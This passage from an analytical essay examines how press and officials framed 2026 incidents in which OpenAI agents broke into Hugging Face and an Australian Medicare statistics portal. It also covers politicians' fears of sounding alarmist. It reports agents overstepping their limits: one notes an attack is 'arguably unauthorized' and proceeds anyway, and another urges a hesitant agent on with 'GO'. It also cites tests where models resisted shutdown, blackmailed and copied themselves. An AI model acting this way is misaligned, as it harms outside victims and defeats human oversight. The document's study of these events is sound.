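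Klingebiel's criticism applies more to the press than to OpenAI. The company's announcement of July 21 did not contain the word "rogue," which came from journalists and members of Congress. OpenAI did boast of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities," but it also admitted that its safeguards and monitoring needed strengthening. Blumenthal and Hawley both wrote of rogue AI, but they still blamed the company.

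Other people dismissed the whole event. Casey Newton collected their arguments in *A big week for AI denialism*, published in his technology newsletter, Platformer. One reader on Bluesky told him that the story was "basically a marketing pitch." Newton replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, had failed to notice for days, and that law enforcement had become involved. He granted that a company might gain something from presenting a failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that the gain could outweigh the risk of an uncontrollable model that might attack other companies. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, so he is not a neutral party.

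His argument is still convincing. Hugging Face had already published its side and was investigating, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its role secret. The announcement then led to a Senate investigation, letters from state attorneys general and a delay to OpenAI's own training runs, which would make it a damaging way to advertise. The marketing critics are right that OpenAI described a failure in flattering words, but that doesn't mean the failure was less serious than it appeared.

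### No robots and no malice

The break-in involved no robots, and nobody found evidence that the agents wished anyone harm. If people judge such reports by their likeness to the film, these differences should have reassured them, and some people were reassured. One of Newton's readers dismissed the agents with "It's not sentient," adding that they had learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Newton answered that a company whose servers are under attack will not care whether the attacker is sentient.

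Several experts argued more carefully that AI agents act on instructions from people. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools said this was "not an AI that goes rogue in that sense," because people had switched off the safeguards and the system had followed its prompt. Thierer said the system "was directed to do something, and then did it." Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told the Los Angeles Times that even the most sophisticated agent will "sit there dormant" until a person gives it an objective.

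They are right that people made the decisions that allowed the break-in. But the prompt explains only why the agents were hacking, not why they hacked Hugging Face. The records OpenAI published in August include an agent's reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and risky, followed by the words "Yet goal solution." Another agent reasoned that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face, and paused. A fellow agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In late July, a heading in Fortune (2026) had claimed that the AI "didn't know it was hacking," which is hard to reconcile with records showing that agents identified the limit and some went past it.

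Officials and security advisers more often saw the absence of malice as a reason for concern. Lieu wrote that the model "was just trying to finish its homework" and that this "should scare you more, not less." Daniel Gardham, a lecturer in cybersecurity, said in the University of Surrey's *OpenAI cyber incident highlights need for stronger AI safeguards* (2026) that the incident was a turning point for his field "rather than evidence of autonomous malicious intent," and recommended better sandboxes. Even people with little patience for AI pessimists took the report seriously. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI* predicted that "AI doomers" would use the incident to demand more oversight, and conceded that "they have a point."

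The retired officer in The Western Journal, Robert Maginnis of the Family Research Council, also rejected the film comparison to stress the danger. The algorithm was "not malicious necessarily," he said, but without proper supervision it would do things people did not want. He thought the larger danger was that China, Russia or organized crime would use such tools against banks and power grids. Lieu's op-ed similarly asks what will happen once somebody gives an AI model bad intent. Both men correctly described a system that did harm without anyone intending it, then turned to human enemies. Reagan's officials had done much the same after *WarGames*, when they wrote a policy about human intruders.

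## The Medicare portal breach in Australia, 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its old training and evaluation records for similar behavior. In August 2026 it found that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance program, in June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack. This time the victim was a government, and reporters could cover the incident as a familiar kind of story, a data breach that a company had been slow to admit. Australian officials could take it seriously or dismiss it without anyone comparing it to Skynet.

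### From skin medicines to a parliamentary hearing

The agent ran on an experimental internal model. Its task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The fullest account of what followed is *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released to parliament on November 23 at a senator's request.

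The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and it read internal files and created a small test file. This happened on June 18 in the United States, before dawn on June 19 in Canberra. The portal does not hold individual claims, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened any patient's records.

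OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12. The company emailed Services Australia on September 10, using an address for public reports of security flaws. Nobody there noticed it until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

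Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 23 while attending the UN General Assembly in New York. He had already complained to Sam Altman. OpenAI apologized in a post dated September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

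Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Jo Briskey, the Labor member of parliament who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable." Kwon said the break-in was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended.

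### An escape report in plain language

OpenAI's email reported a real escape in language very unlike *The Terminator*. It described a "security vulnerability" that a model had found in the portal. In Entman's terms, the email framed the problem as a flaw in a website and the remedy as a repair. The cybersecurity staff who read it acted accordingly, checking whether the flaw was real and starting to fix it.

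The committee asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon answered that his colleagues "were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact technical staff, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Their understanding of the event therefore influenced who heard about it first. An email that opened by saying an AI agent had broken into a government server would probably have reached a minister sooner, even without mentioning a film.

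But the wording cannot explain most of the delay. OpenAI waited about a month after finding the breach because, Kwon said, it wanted more facts. Services Australia missed the email at first because it checked that inbox only once a day, and a weekend then passed before staff began testing the flaw. The way the report sounded does not seem to have made any official doubt it.

A sober report can also be wrong. The email said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials (passwords and similar keys). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI said in its apology that the model had accessed credentials, internal files and statistics.

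### What ministers and reporters called it

Albanese said that the agent had "infiltrated" a government website and, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported, "didn't accept 'no' for an answer." Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said it had chosen to "scale the fence." Both men identified the alarming part of an escape report, that a system met a limit and went past it. According to the recognition claim, film imagery helps officials to see this, but Albanese and Marles did so with everyday images of a pushy person and a trespasser.

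The headlines about Albanese's disclosure were similarly plain. Seven examples are those of Information Age's first report, SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), The Queenslander's *‘Unacceptable’: OpenAI agent hacks Medicare website* (2026), Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) and, in two publications for security specialists, Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) and Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). All seven used a form of the word "hack," and three quoted Albanese's "unacceptable." None used "rogue" or referred to a film.

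The table counts what appeared in the full text of six articles, because a headline can be plainer than the story beneath it. SBS News and Information Age covered the disclosure. A News covered the apology, as did Xinhua in *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). KBC covered the hearing, as did an Agence France-Presse story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

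| What the article mentioned | Articles out of six |
|---|---|
| Hacking, a breach or unauthorized access | 6 |
| The delay in telling the government | 5 |
| An apology, a hearing or possible legal action | 5 |
| Whether the agent reached personal records | 3 |
| "Rogue" | 2 |
| The word "privacy" | 0 |
| Skynet, the Terminator, any other film or "science fiction" | 0 |

In the remarks quoted in these articles, ministers and committee members did not mention films either. Reporters also paid less attention to privacy than one might expect after a break-in at a health agency, presumably because the files held no patient records. They complained mainly that OpenAI had taken so long.

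The six articles and seven headlines are a small sample of the coverage of a story that dominated the Australian news, and they include no opinion columns or social media posts, where a Skynet joke would be most likely. Five of the seven July articles on Hugging Face mentioned films or science fiction, but neither group was a random sample, so the two counts do not measure how much the imagery declined. They do show that the Medicare story could reach readers without it. Officials still responded seriously, so film imagery is evidently not necessary for them to act on an escape report.

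### Measured against ordinary data breaches

Plain reporting of the breach could also mislead readers. Cyprus Mail set the story beside a list of seven earlier Australian data breaches. Hackers had exposed the data of 9.5 million customers of the telephone company Optus in 2022, and of about 12.9 million people through the prescription service MediSecure in 2024. Judged by the number of people exposed, the Medicare breach looks minor, since there is no evidence that anyone's personal details got out.

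Marles judged it similarly, saying that the government was taking the matter very seriously but that "the impact of this incident is relatively minor." That was a fair description of the damage, and an acting prime minister has good reason to calm people who depend on Medicare. But counting exposed records does not explain why a model working on a question about skin medicines broke into a server, or what it might do with a harder task and a more sensitive system. Someone who relaxes because no patient data was lost is making much the same mistake as someone who relaxes because the agent isn't conscious, since both are judging the event by its likeness to something else.

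Marles also said that the agent's contact with three other agencies appeared "entirely normal." Five days later OpenAI said that its models had accessed systems at all three, though not individual crime or medical records. His reassurance may reflect haste more than his understanding of AI, since he spoke before anyone had finished investigating.

As well as addressing the lost data, Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intruder. He was milder when OpenAI apologized, calling the company constructive and open. According to Xinhua, he said people had seen the risks of AI "exposed" but that Australia still wanted the benefits.

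### What Australia asked for

The government set up a taskforce on September 24 to look for gaps in the law and consider whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences," but government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, said companies should report incidents promptly, completely and to the right people, and that OpenAI had not done so.

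| Subject | After Hugging Face (United States and Britain) | After the Medicare breach (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Control of models | Power to order a shutdown; security audits; testing before release | Stronger safety requirements; developers answerable for what their agents do |
| Reporting | Notice of serious incidents within 15 days, with an exemption for tests | Mandatory reporting under consideration |
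| Evidence | Letters demanding logs and internal communications | A forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate; a public hearing |
| Penalties | Fines of up to $20 million for defying an emergency order | Heavier penalties; possible referral to the police |
| The victim's own defenses | Little attention | A review of government systems; the portal's data to move to a newer platform |

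The lists overlap a good deal. The Australian demands put more weight on notification and on the government's own computers, unsurprisingly, since the government had learned of the breach 84 days late. OpenAI had been much quicker to admit its part in the Hugging Face attack, so American officials had less reason to complain of concealment. Nobody prominent in the Australian case proposed a kill switch, probably because the Medicare agent was no longer running when Albanese heard about it. The absence of Skynet imagery is a weaker explanation, since the American bill predates "Skynet Day."

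The breach did not start Australia's lawmaking on AI either. On July 15, Albanese announced an Office for AI and a national standard (Rintoul, *News and politics*, 2026), the day before Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. On August 26, he and the state leaders agreed on national AI laws for early 2027, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* and MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026). OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by then, but the government did not. Albanese later called the incident "a clear illustration" of why he wanted standards.

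The breach probably mattered more for the details of regulation, especially the reporting rule. Critics called for compulsory notices and bigger fines, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*, and Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome a clear duty to report. No American law required the company to disclose such incidents, but the European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI reported the Medicare breach about 30 days after finding it, so it would have missed a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, if the law counted the theft of some statistics as serious.

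Whether a reporting law covers tests would matter even more, because the Medicare agent was an unreleased model in internal training and evaluation. An Australian law with exemptions like those in the American Kill Switch Act might not cover the incident that ministers cite in its favor. OpenAI has since shown that faster notice is possible. Kwon said that the company now monitors its models in real time during training, and that in the week before the hearing it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

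### Why the two incidents are hard to compare

The effect of the imagery is hard to isolate by comparing the Australian breach with the attack on Hugging Face, because almost everything else differed too. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, whereas the known facts in Australia involve one agent, some files and a flaw in an old website. A milder incident may attract fewer film comparisons and lead ministers to call for less simply because it is milder.

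Australian officials also had little need to decide whether to believe OpenAI, because Services Australia owned the server and its staff tested the flaw themselves within days. Members of Congress, by contrast, were judging an attack by one private company's software on another's. The politics also differed. Medicare is a trusted institution, and in a JWS Research survey in August, 44 percent of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17 percent as an opportunity. The prime minister would have risked losing voters' support if he had sounded relaxed about the breach, though he also wanted American AI companies to invest in the country.

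The Medicare case also came after the Hugging Face case. When Albanese spoke in New York, newspapers had been reporting for two months on agents that broke into other people's computers, sometimes under Skynet headlines. An Australian minister could picture such a break-in from a real example instead of a film. Some officials may also have remembered the imagery from July, even though nobody repeated it in September.

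## What officials say about sounding alarmist, 2023 to 2026

Anthony Albanese could say bluntly that an AI agent had broken into a government website because the agency that owned the site had confirmed it. Officials who warn about AI before anything has gone wrong have less evidence to cite, and some have worried about sounding alarmist.

Hillary Clinton described the worry about sounding alarmist in *What Happened* (2017), published after she lost the 2016 presidential election. She recalled that she came home from every campaign trip to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI, and that her staff "lived in fear" of her bringing up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. "Maybe I should have," she added. She also asked readers whether they had ever seen a film about thinking machines that ended well. Clinton was comfortable using film imagery to explain her alarm, but her advisers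 dreaded how voters would react to it, an example of the giggle factor. However, they were worried about a forecast rather than a report of a real event, and campaign staff steer candidates away from many subjects that don't win votes.

### Sunak's disclaimer

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, spoke about AI at the Royal Society in London on October 26, 2023, shortly before hosting the first global summit on AI safety. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) covered chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and fraud before the risk that humanity could "lose control of AI completely."

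He hedged that warning heavily. He called such cases unlikely and extreme, quoted the statement about extinction that hundreds of AI experts had signed, and told people not to lose sleep over it. "I don't want to be alarmist," he said, and added that some experts thought it would never happen. He did not mention any film. Four days later, his article in The Irish Times (2023) repeated the disclaimer in almost the same words, so it was probably a prepared line.

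Sunak may not have been afraid of ridicule. He promised his listeners "peace of mind" three times, and a prime minister has good reason not to frighten people about something he cannot yet prevent. His hedges were also fair, since experts did disagree, and they did not stop him from acting. In the same speech he announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, on top of £100 million for a taskforce. He refused to "rush to regulate," but he called that a point of principle and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand.

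The disclaimer did not protect Sunak from jokes. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, Heale (2023) recalled that a scientist had nicknamed him "Dr Death" during the pandemic, and suggested that "Dr Doom" now suited him better. The article appeared on the day of the speech in The Spectator, a magazine that Conservatives read. Heale based the joke on Sunak's remarks about superintelligence and extinction, so a politician can evidently attract this kind of mockery without science-fiction imagery.

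### What British lawmakers would sign

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has tried to get British lawmakers to state the danger publicly. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez started in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers her meetings up to mid-May 2025, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* continues the account to February 2026.

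She asked each lawmaker to support a short statement. According to the statement, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security." Its supporters ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. When ControlAI first showed this text to some members of Parliament (MPs) and their staff, they all gave the same warning: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it."

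Many lawmakers did add their names. The most recent figures below come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum.

| | By mid-May 2025 | By February 2026 | By May 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Over 70 lawmakers, and 8 meetings with staff only | 126 first briefings with lawmakers and 14 with staff only | More than 160 meetings |
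| Public supporters | About 1 in 3 of the lawmakers she met | Over 100 | 125: 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures |

Of the 140 first briefings, 42 percent were with the House of Commons, 35 percent with the House of Lords and 22 percent with the other legislatures.

The MPs and staff who predicted failure were guessing at other people's views. Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when many people privately hold a view but each assumes the others would reject it. The campaign's progress is consistent with that. García Martínez writes that the first supporters were the hardest to win because they saw more risk in taking a stance. Once about 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they already trusted. By May 2026, according to lgonza, about 48.5 percent of the lawmakers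 who were not supporters before a meeting had gone on to sign.

This is some of the best evidence that lawmakers held back out of fear for their reputations, and that this fear can fade. But the numbers may have risen for other reasons. García Martínez had improved her pitch, and a lawmaker who agrees to a meeting at a friend's suggestion is probably already sympathetic. Some of those she briefed early may have taken months to decide. She attributes lawmakers' growing interest to the spread of sexualized deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

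The statement is also safer to sign than its critics assumed. Its sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so a signatory who faces a hostile question can point to the Nobel laureates. García Martínez recommends doing the same in conversation. If she says herself that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker asks how, and she has to prove it with no authority of her own. When she hands over the experts' statement instead, the lawmaker reads the names and sometimes remarks, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." Sunak had also protected himself with the experts' statement. An adviser with an escape report could similarly open with the victim's confirmation or the investigators' findings instead of her own opinion.

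García Martínez does not include films in her list of objections. Some lawmakers suspected company heads of exaggerating to attract investment. One lawmaker trusted company boards to stop anything dangerous, and a staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The closest thing to film imagery was the common assumption that an AI must be conscious or evil to scheme against people, which she tries to correct before it derails the conversation. The misdirection claim predicts this assumption, although people could also get it from everyday talk about computers that "want" things.

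### Doubts about the campaign's numbers

Neither García Martínez nor lgonza is independent. García Martínez is a campaigner reporting on her own meetings. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft. Other people can check the list of supporters, but not what lawmakers said in private.

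Politeness makes those conversations harder to interpret. García Martínez says parliamentarians will not say "I think this is stupid" to a visitor's face, so she counts signatures instead of compliments. She would not have heard if a lawmaker laughed about the meeting afterwards. She also recalls making one parliamentarian uneasy by taking notes too frantically, perhaps because the lawmaker had said something not meant to be shared.

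By lgonza's estimate, about 9 percent of parliamentarians have signed. ControlAI also concentrated on lawmakers outside the government and had roughly one documented meeting with a minister, while the AI industry and its allies had at least 530. Ministers and their advisers would have to decide what to do about an escape report, and they have more to lose than backbenchers do by seeming excitable. However, the 93 supporters at Westminster were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. Only MPs face voters, so fear of looking foolish to them was probably not what held most people back.

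Some supporters did more than sign. On March 18, 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The House had not considered it when lgonza wrote. The amendment and the draft of the American AI Kill Switch Act both came before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

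Readers raised other doubts about the first account when García Martínez posted it on the forum LessWrong as leticiagarcia (2025). One complained that critics of AI in the media sounded "simultaneously over technical and apocalyptic," and that lawmakers would not spend time on the issue until voters pressed them. Another thought that AI "Alarmism" was getting lost among all the other alarms policymakers hear. Limited attention would be a more ordinary obstacle than ridicule. García Martínez found that most MPs have three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, so an issue can go unexamined because nobody has time for it.

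A third reader asked whether Sunak's focus on extreme risks had caused a backlash. leticiagarcia replied that it had not. This surprised her because opposition parties rarely praise a government's initiative. After winning the 2024 election, Labour kept Sunak's institute under a new name and promised to give it a basis in law. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic." He cited an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and he did not apologize for sounding alarmed in the passage that García Martínez quotes. She acknowledges that the Labour government talks more about economic growth than about loss of control.

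### Soares on private worry and plain speech

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports a similar gap between private and public speech in Washington. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published shortly before his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries. He feared that AI systems would improve themselves until they wiped out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

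Soares concludes that advisers are wrong to hide their real concerns. Listeners notice a speaker's manner, so a speaker who seems ashamed of a worry encourages them to treat it as shameful. A speaker who substitutes a milder worry also proposes remedies that don't fit the real one, and listeners notice that something is wrong. skluug made much the same complaint about people who deny that AI risk resembles *Terminator*.

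Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he summarizes it, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to say openly that AI threatened extinction, but they did not. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Soares thinks politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance mistook it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. He considers that mistake reasonable, because people who expected AI to kill everyone would not ask for an annual report. A friend who had helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares admits that the episode fits both views.

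The dinner does not show that speaking boldly persuades officials, because this official was already worried. It shows only that the guests had misjudged him. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares tells what appears to be the same story with terrorists in place of Iran, and he says elsewhere that he is not free to share all the details. Even if officials have become more receptive, the reason may be more capable AI systems rather than more courageous advocates.

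The book's endorsements are easier to check. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised it in private would do so in public. Several endorsers, including Fiona Hill and Suzanne Spaulding, had already left senior government posts. This pattern would be expected if speaking out is risky for people in office, but sitting legislators could have other reasons not to endorse a book that predicts human extinction, such as disagreeing with it.

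Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who had once complained that people took AI for science fiction, gave a qualified endorsement. He was skeptical that AI was on course to cause extinction, but allowed that this might reflect "a failure of imagination on my part." He still wanted governments to take precautions against the worst outcomes, and he said so without sounding dismissive or alarmist.

Soares and García Martínez would both tell an adviser to state the alarming fact plainly. Soares's advice can be read as a call to sound certain, but he explains in a footnote that by cowardice he means leaving out the real concern, not using a gentle tone. García Martínez would reject a call to sound certain. She writes that confidence carries little weight in Parliament, where people are always trying to influence lawmakers, and that it often arouses suspicion. She recommends knowing the details and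 admitting what one does not know. In an escape report, speaking plainly should also mean saying what remains unknown, which OpenAI's first email about the Medicare breach did not do clearly enough.

People who want action disagree about the wording. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians but argues against opening with extinction, drawing on the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues. It also cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years while warnings about extinction became more common. The fall may have had other causes. A lawmaker who has set aside 45 minutes for a briefing and can ask questions may also react differently from the public.

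### A Luddite and the future Skynet

Transcripts of congressional hearings are a useful check on campaigns' accounts of what officials say, because they record members' words whether or not they help a campaign. The House transcript of a June 5, 2025, Oversight Committee hearing on the government's use of AI records Scott Perry, a Pennsylvania Republican, listing laboratory tests in which AI models had resisted shutdown, resorted to blackmail and tried to copy themselves to another server. "Now, that might seem like the view of a Luddite," he said, before adding that he had "pages and pages" of examples.

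Perry's remark is a rare case of an official showing, on the record, that he knew how a warning about AI control might sound. He was afraid of seeming hostile to technology, rather than of seeming to believe in films. He conflated several experiments, and although he said these things had happened in tests, he did not explain that researchers had set up the situations. Nobody in the transcript mocked him. One witness called it "a real concern" and pointed to existing guidelines for responsible AI. Perry asked whether the guidelines were adequate and said he wanted to know the systems were right "before we hand this thing the nuclear codes." He had moved from software that disables a shutdown script to machines that might start a nuclear war, as in *WarGames* and *The Terminator*, though he mentioned neither film.

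Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was less cautious. In the same week she was campaigning against a clause in President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. FOX 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) quotes her as saying that taking people's private property "to link the future Skynet is not very Republican." She feared the government would use eminent domain, its power to take private land for public use, to build AI infrastructure. She used "Skynet" to mean a system that would need land and cables, not an AI that had escaped control.

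Greene voted for the bill in May without having read the clause. Nitzberg (2025), in *Marjorie Taylor Greene sounds alarm over AI provision*, reported her saying that she would have opposed the bill had she known about it. States' rights explain her change of position better than fear of Skynet does. She called the clause "a violation of state rights" and, at the hearing on June 5, "a pause for 10 years in federalism," according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. Many Republicans who have no opinion about AI care about federalism, the division of power between Washington and the states. She also feared for manufacturing jobs in her district. Her one worry about the technology itself was that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

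The support Greene received was also about state law. Melanie Stansbury, a New Mexico Democrat and an unlikely ally, told the hearing that she agreed with "literally everything" Greene had said on the House floor the day before, and explained that the clause would prevent states from protecting their own citizens. Greene's use of the film name did not put Stansbury off, if she heard it, and there is no sign that it won her over. It gave Greene a memorable line and did her little apparent harm. A politician who wants attention can take that risk more easily than an adviser who needs colleagues to trust her judgment.

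### From April to September 2026

On April 16, 2026, a House subcommittee held a less formal discussion with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article that Rep. Dave Min's office put online, reports it in detail. Members seem to have spoken more freely than they usually do at hearings. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands." Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would put safeguards in place and imagined the house "on fire" in ten years.

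Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, went furthest. He granted that AI was "not going anywhere," then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction." A question commits a politician to less than a statement. Ronald Reagan had also asked one after *WarGames*, but Crane got his answer immediately. Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, said, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research because people needed to know much more about how the models worked.

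Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, used science fiction as praise, saying that one company's automated factories were "the closest thing to Star Trek I've ever seen." He later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had judged the action immoral. A system that overruled its commanders in this way would be a real control problem, but almost the reverse of Skynet, because it would be preventing killing.

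By September, members of Congress were giving warnings as well as asking questions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* collected their reactions after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could end humanity. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first." Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont invited colleagues to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers," and IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that he was preparing a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia hoped such warnings would help his colleagues understand the need for broad and swift regulation, which implies that he thought many of them did not. None of these members mentioned a film or promised not to be alarmist in the remarks Axios quotes.

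Cruz is the most informative of them because his public tone changed. In early 2025 he asked Elon Musk on his podcast, "How real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity?" Soares thought it a good sign that Cruz had asked at all, but concedes in MIRI's essay that Cruz's tone was rather dismissive. In September 2026 Cruz dropped the joke about robots, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed. He may have changed his mind about the danger, about what it was safe to say, or both.

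The worry about sounding alarmist seems to have eased after July 2026, at least among American legislators who speak in public. But it had already been easing before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By then, Perry and Crane had spoken up and all 125 of ControlAI's supporters had signed. The break-in also doesn't fully explain the shift in September. Coxon's warning had drawn 142 million views on X, and Axios reported that the companies feared both parties would turn against AI before the November elections. Sanders and Lieu were already calling for restrictions. As in July, the record doesn't include officials who kept quiet.

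Public hostility to AI may have reversed officials' incentive to avoid sounding alarmist. Senators risked looking foolish if they warned about AI in 2023, but could look complacent if they stayed calm in September 2026. If so, strong public statements have become less reliable evidence of what officials believe. For example, a legislator who signed ControlAI's statement when it had only ten supporters was probably more convinced than one who denounced AI in the same week as many others.

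### What Vance said about a pause

Even officials who take loss of control seriously may see no way to act on it without other countries. Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, a story-like forecast of how AI might develop over the next few years, when an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether the government could pause AI development if a system seemed to be getting out of control. The interviewer said he did not mean "the ultimate Skynet scenario," presumably to keep the question from sounding silly.

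In the exchange that MIRI reproduces, Vance said he did not know, because China (the P.R.C.) might not pause as well, and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." He did not laugh or call the question science fiction. Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real issue, but some of his friends thought the answer showed that Vance was determined to keep racing. Both interpretations are reasonable. Perry had combined the same two concerns at the House hearing, where he said that the United States "has to win the race" shortly after listing the ways in which AI models had disobeyed people.

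Sunak had tried to make such cooperation easier. He invited China to his summit despite some objections, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. He also said that countries lacked "a shared understanding of the risks that we face," and proposed that an international panel of experts write a report on the science. The report that Kyle cited in Munich grew out of this proposal. A minister who cites it can warn about loss of control on the authority of scientists from many countries, and so is less likely to seem alarmist. But the report cannot settle Vance's question of whether China would stop if the United States did.
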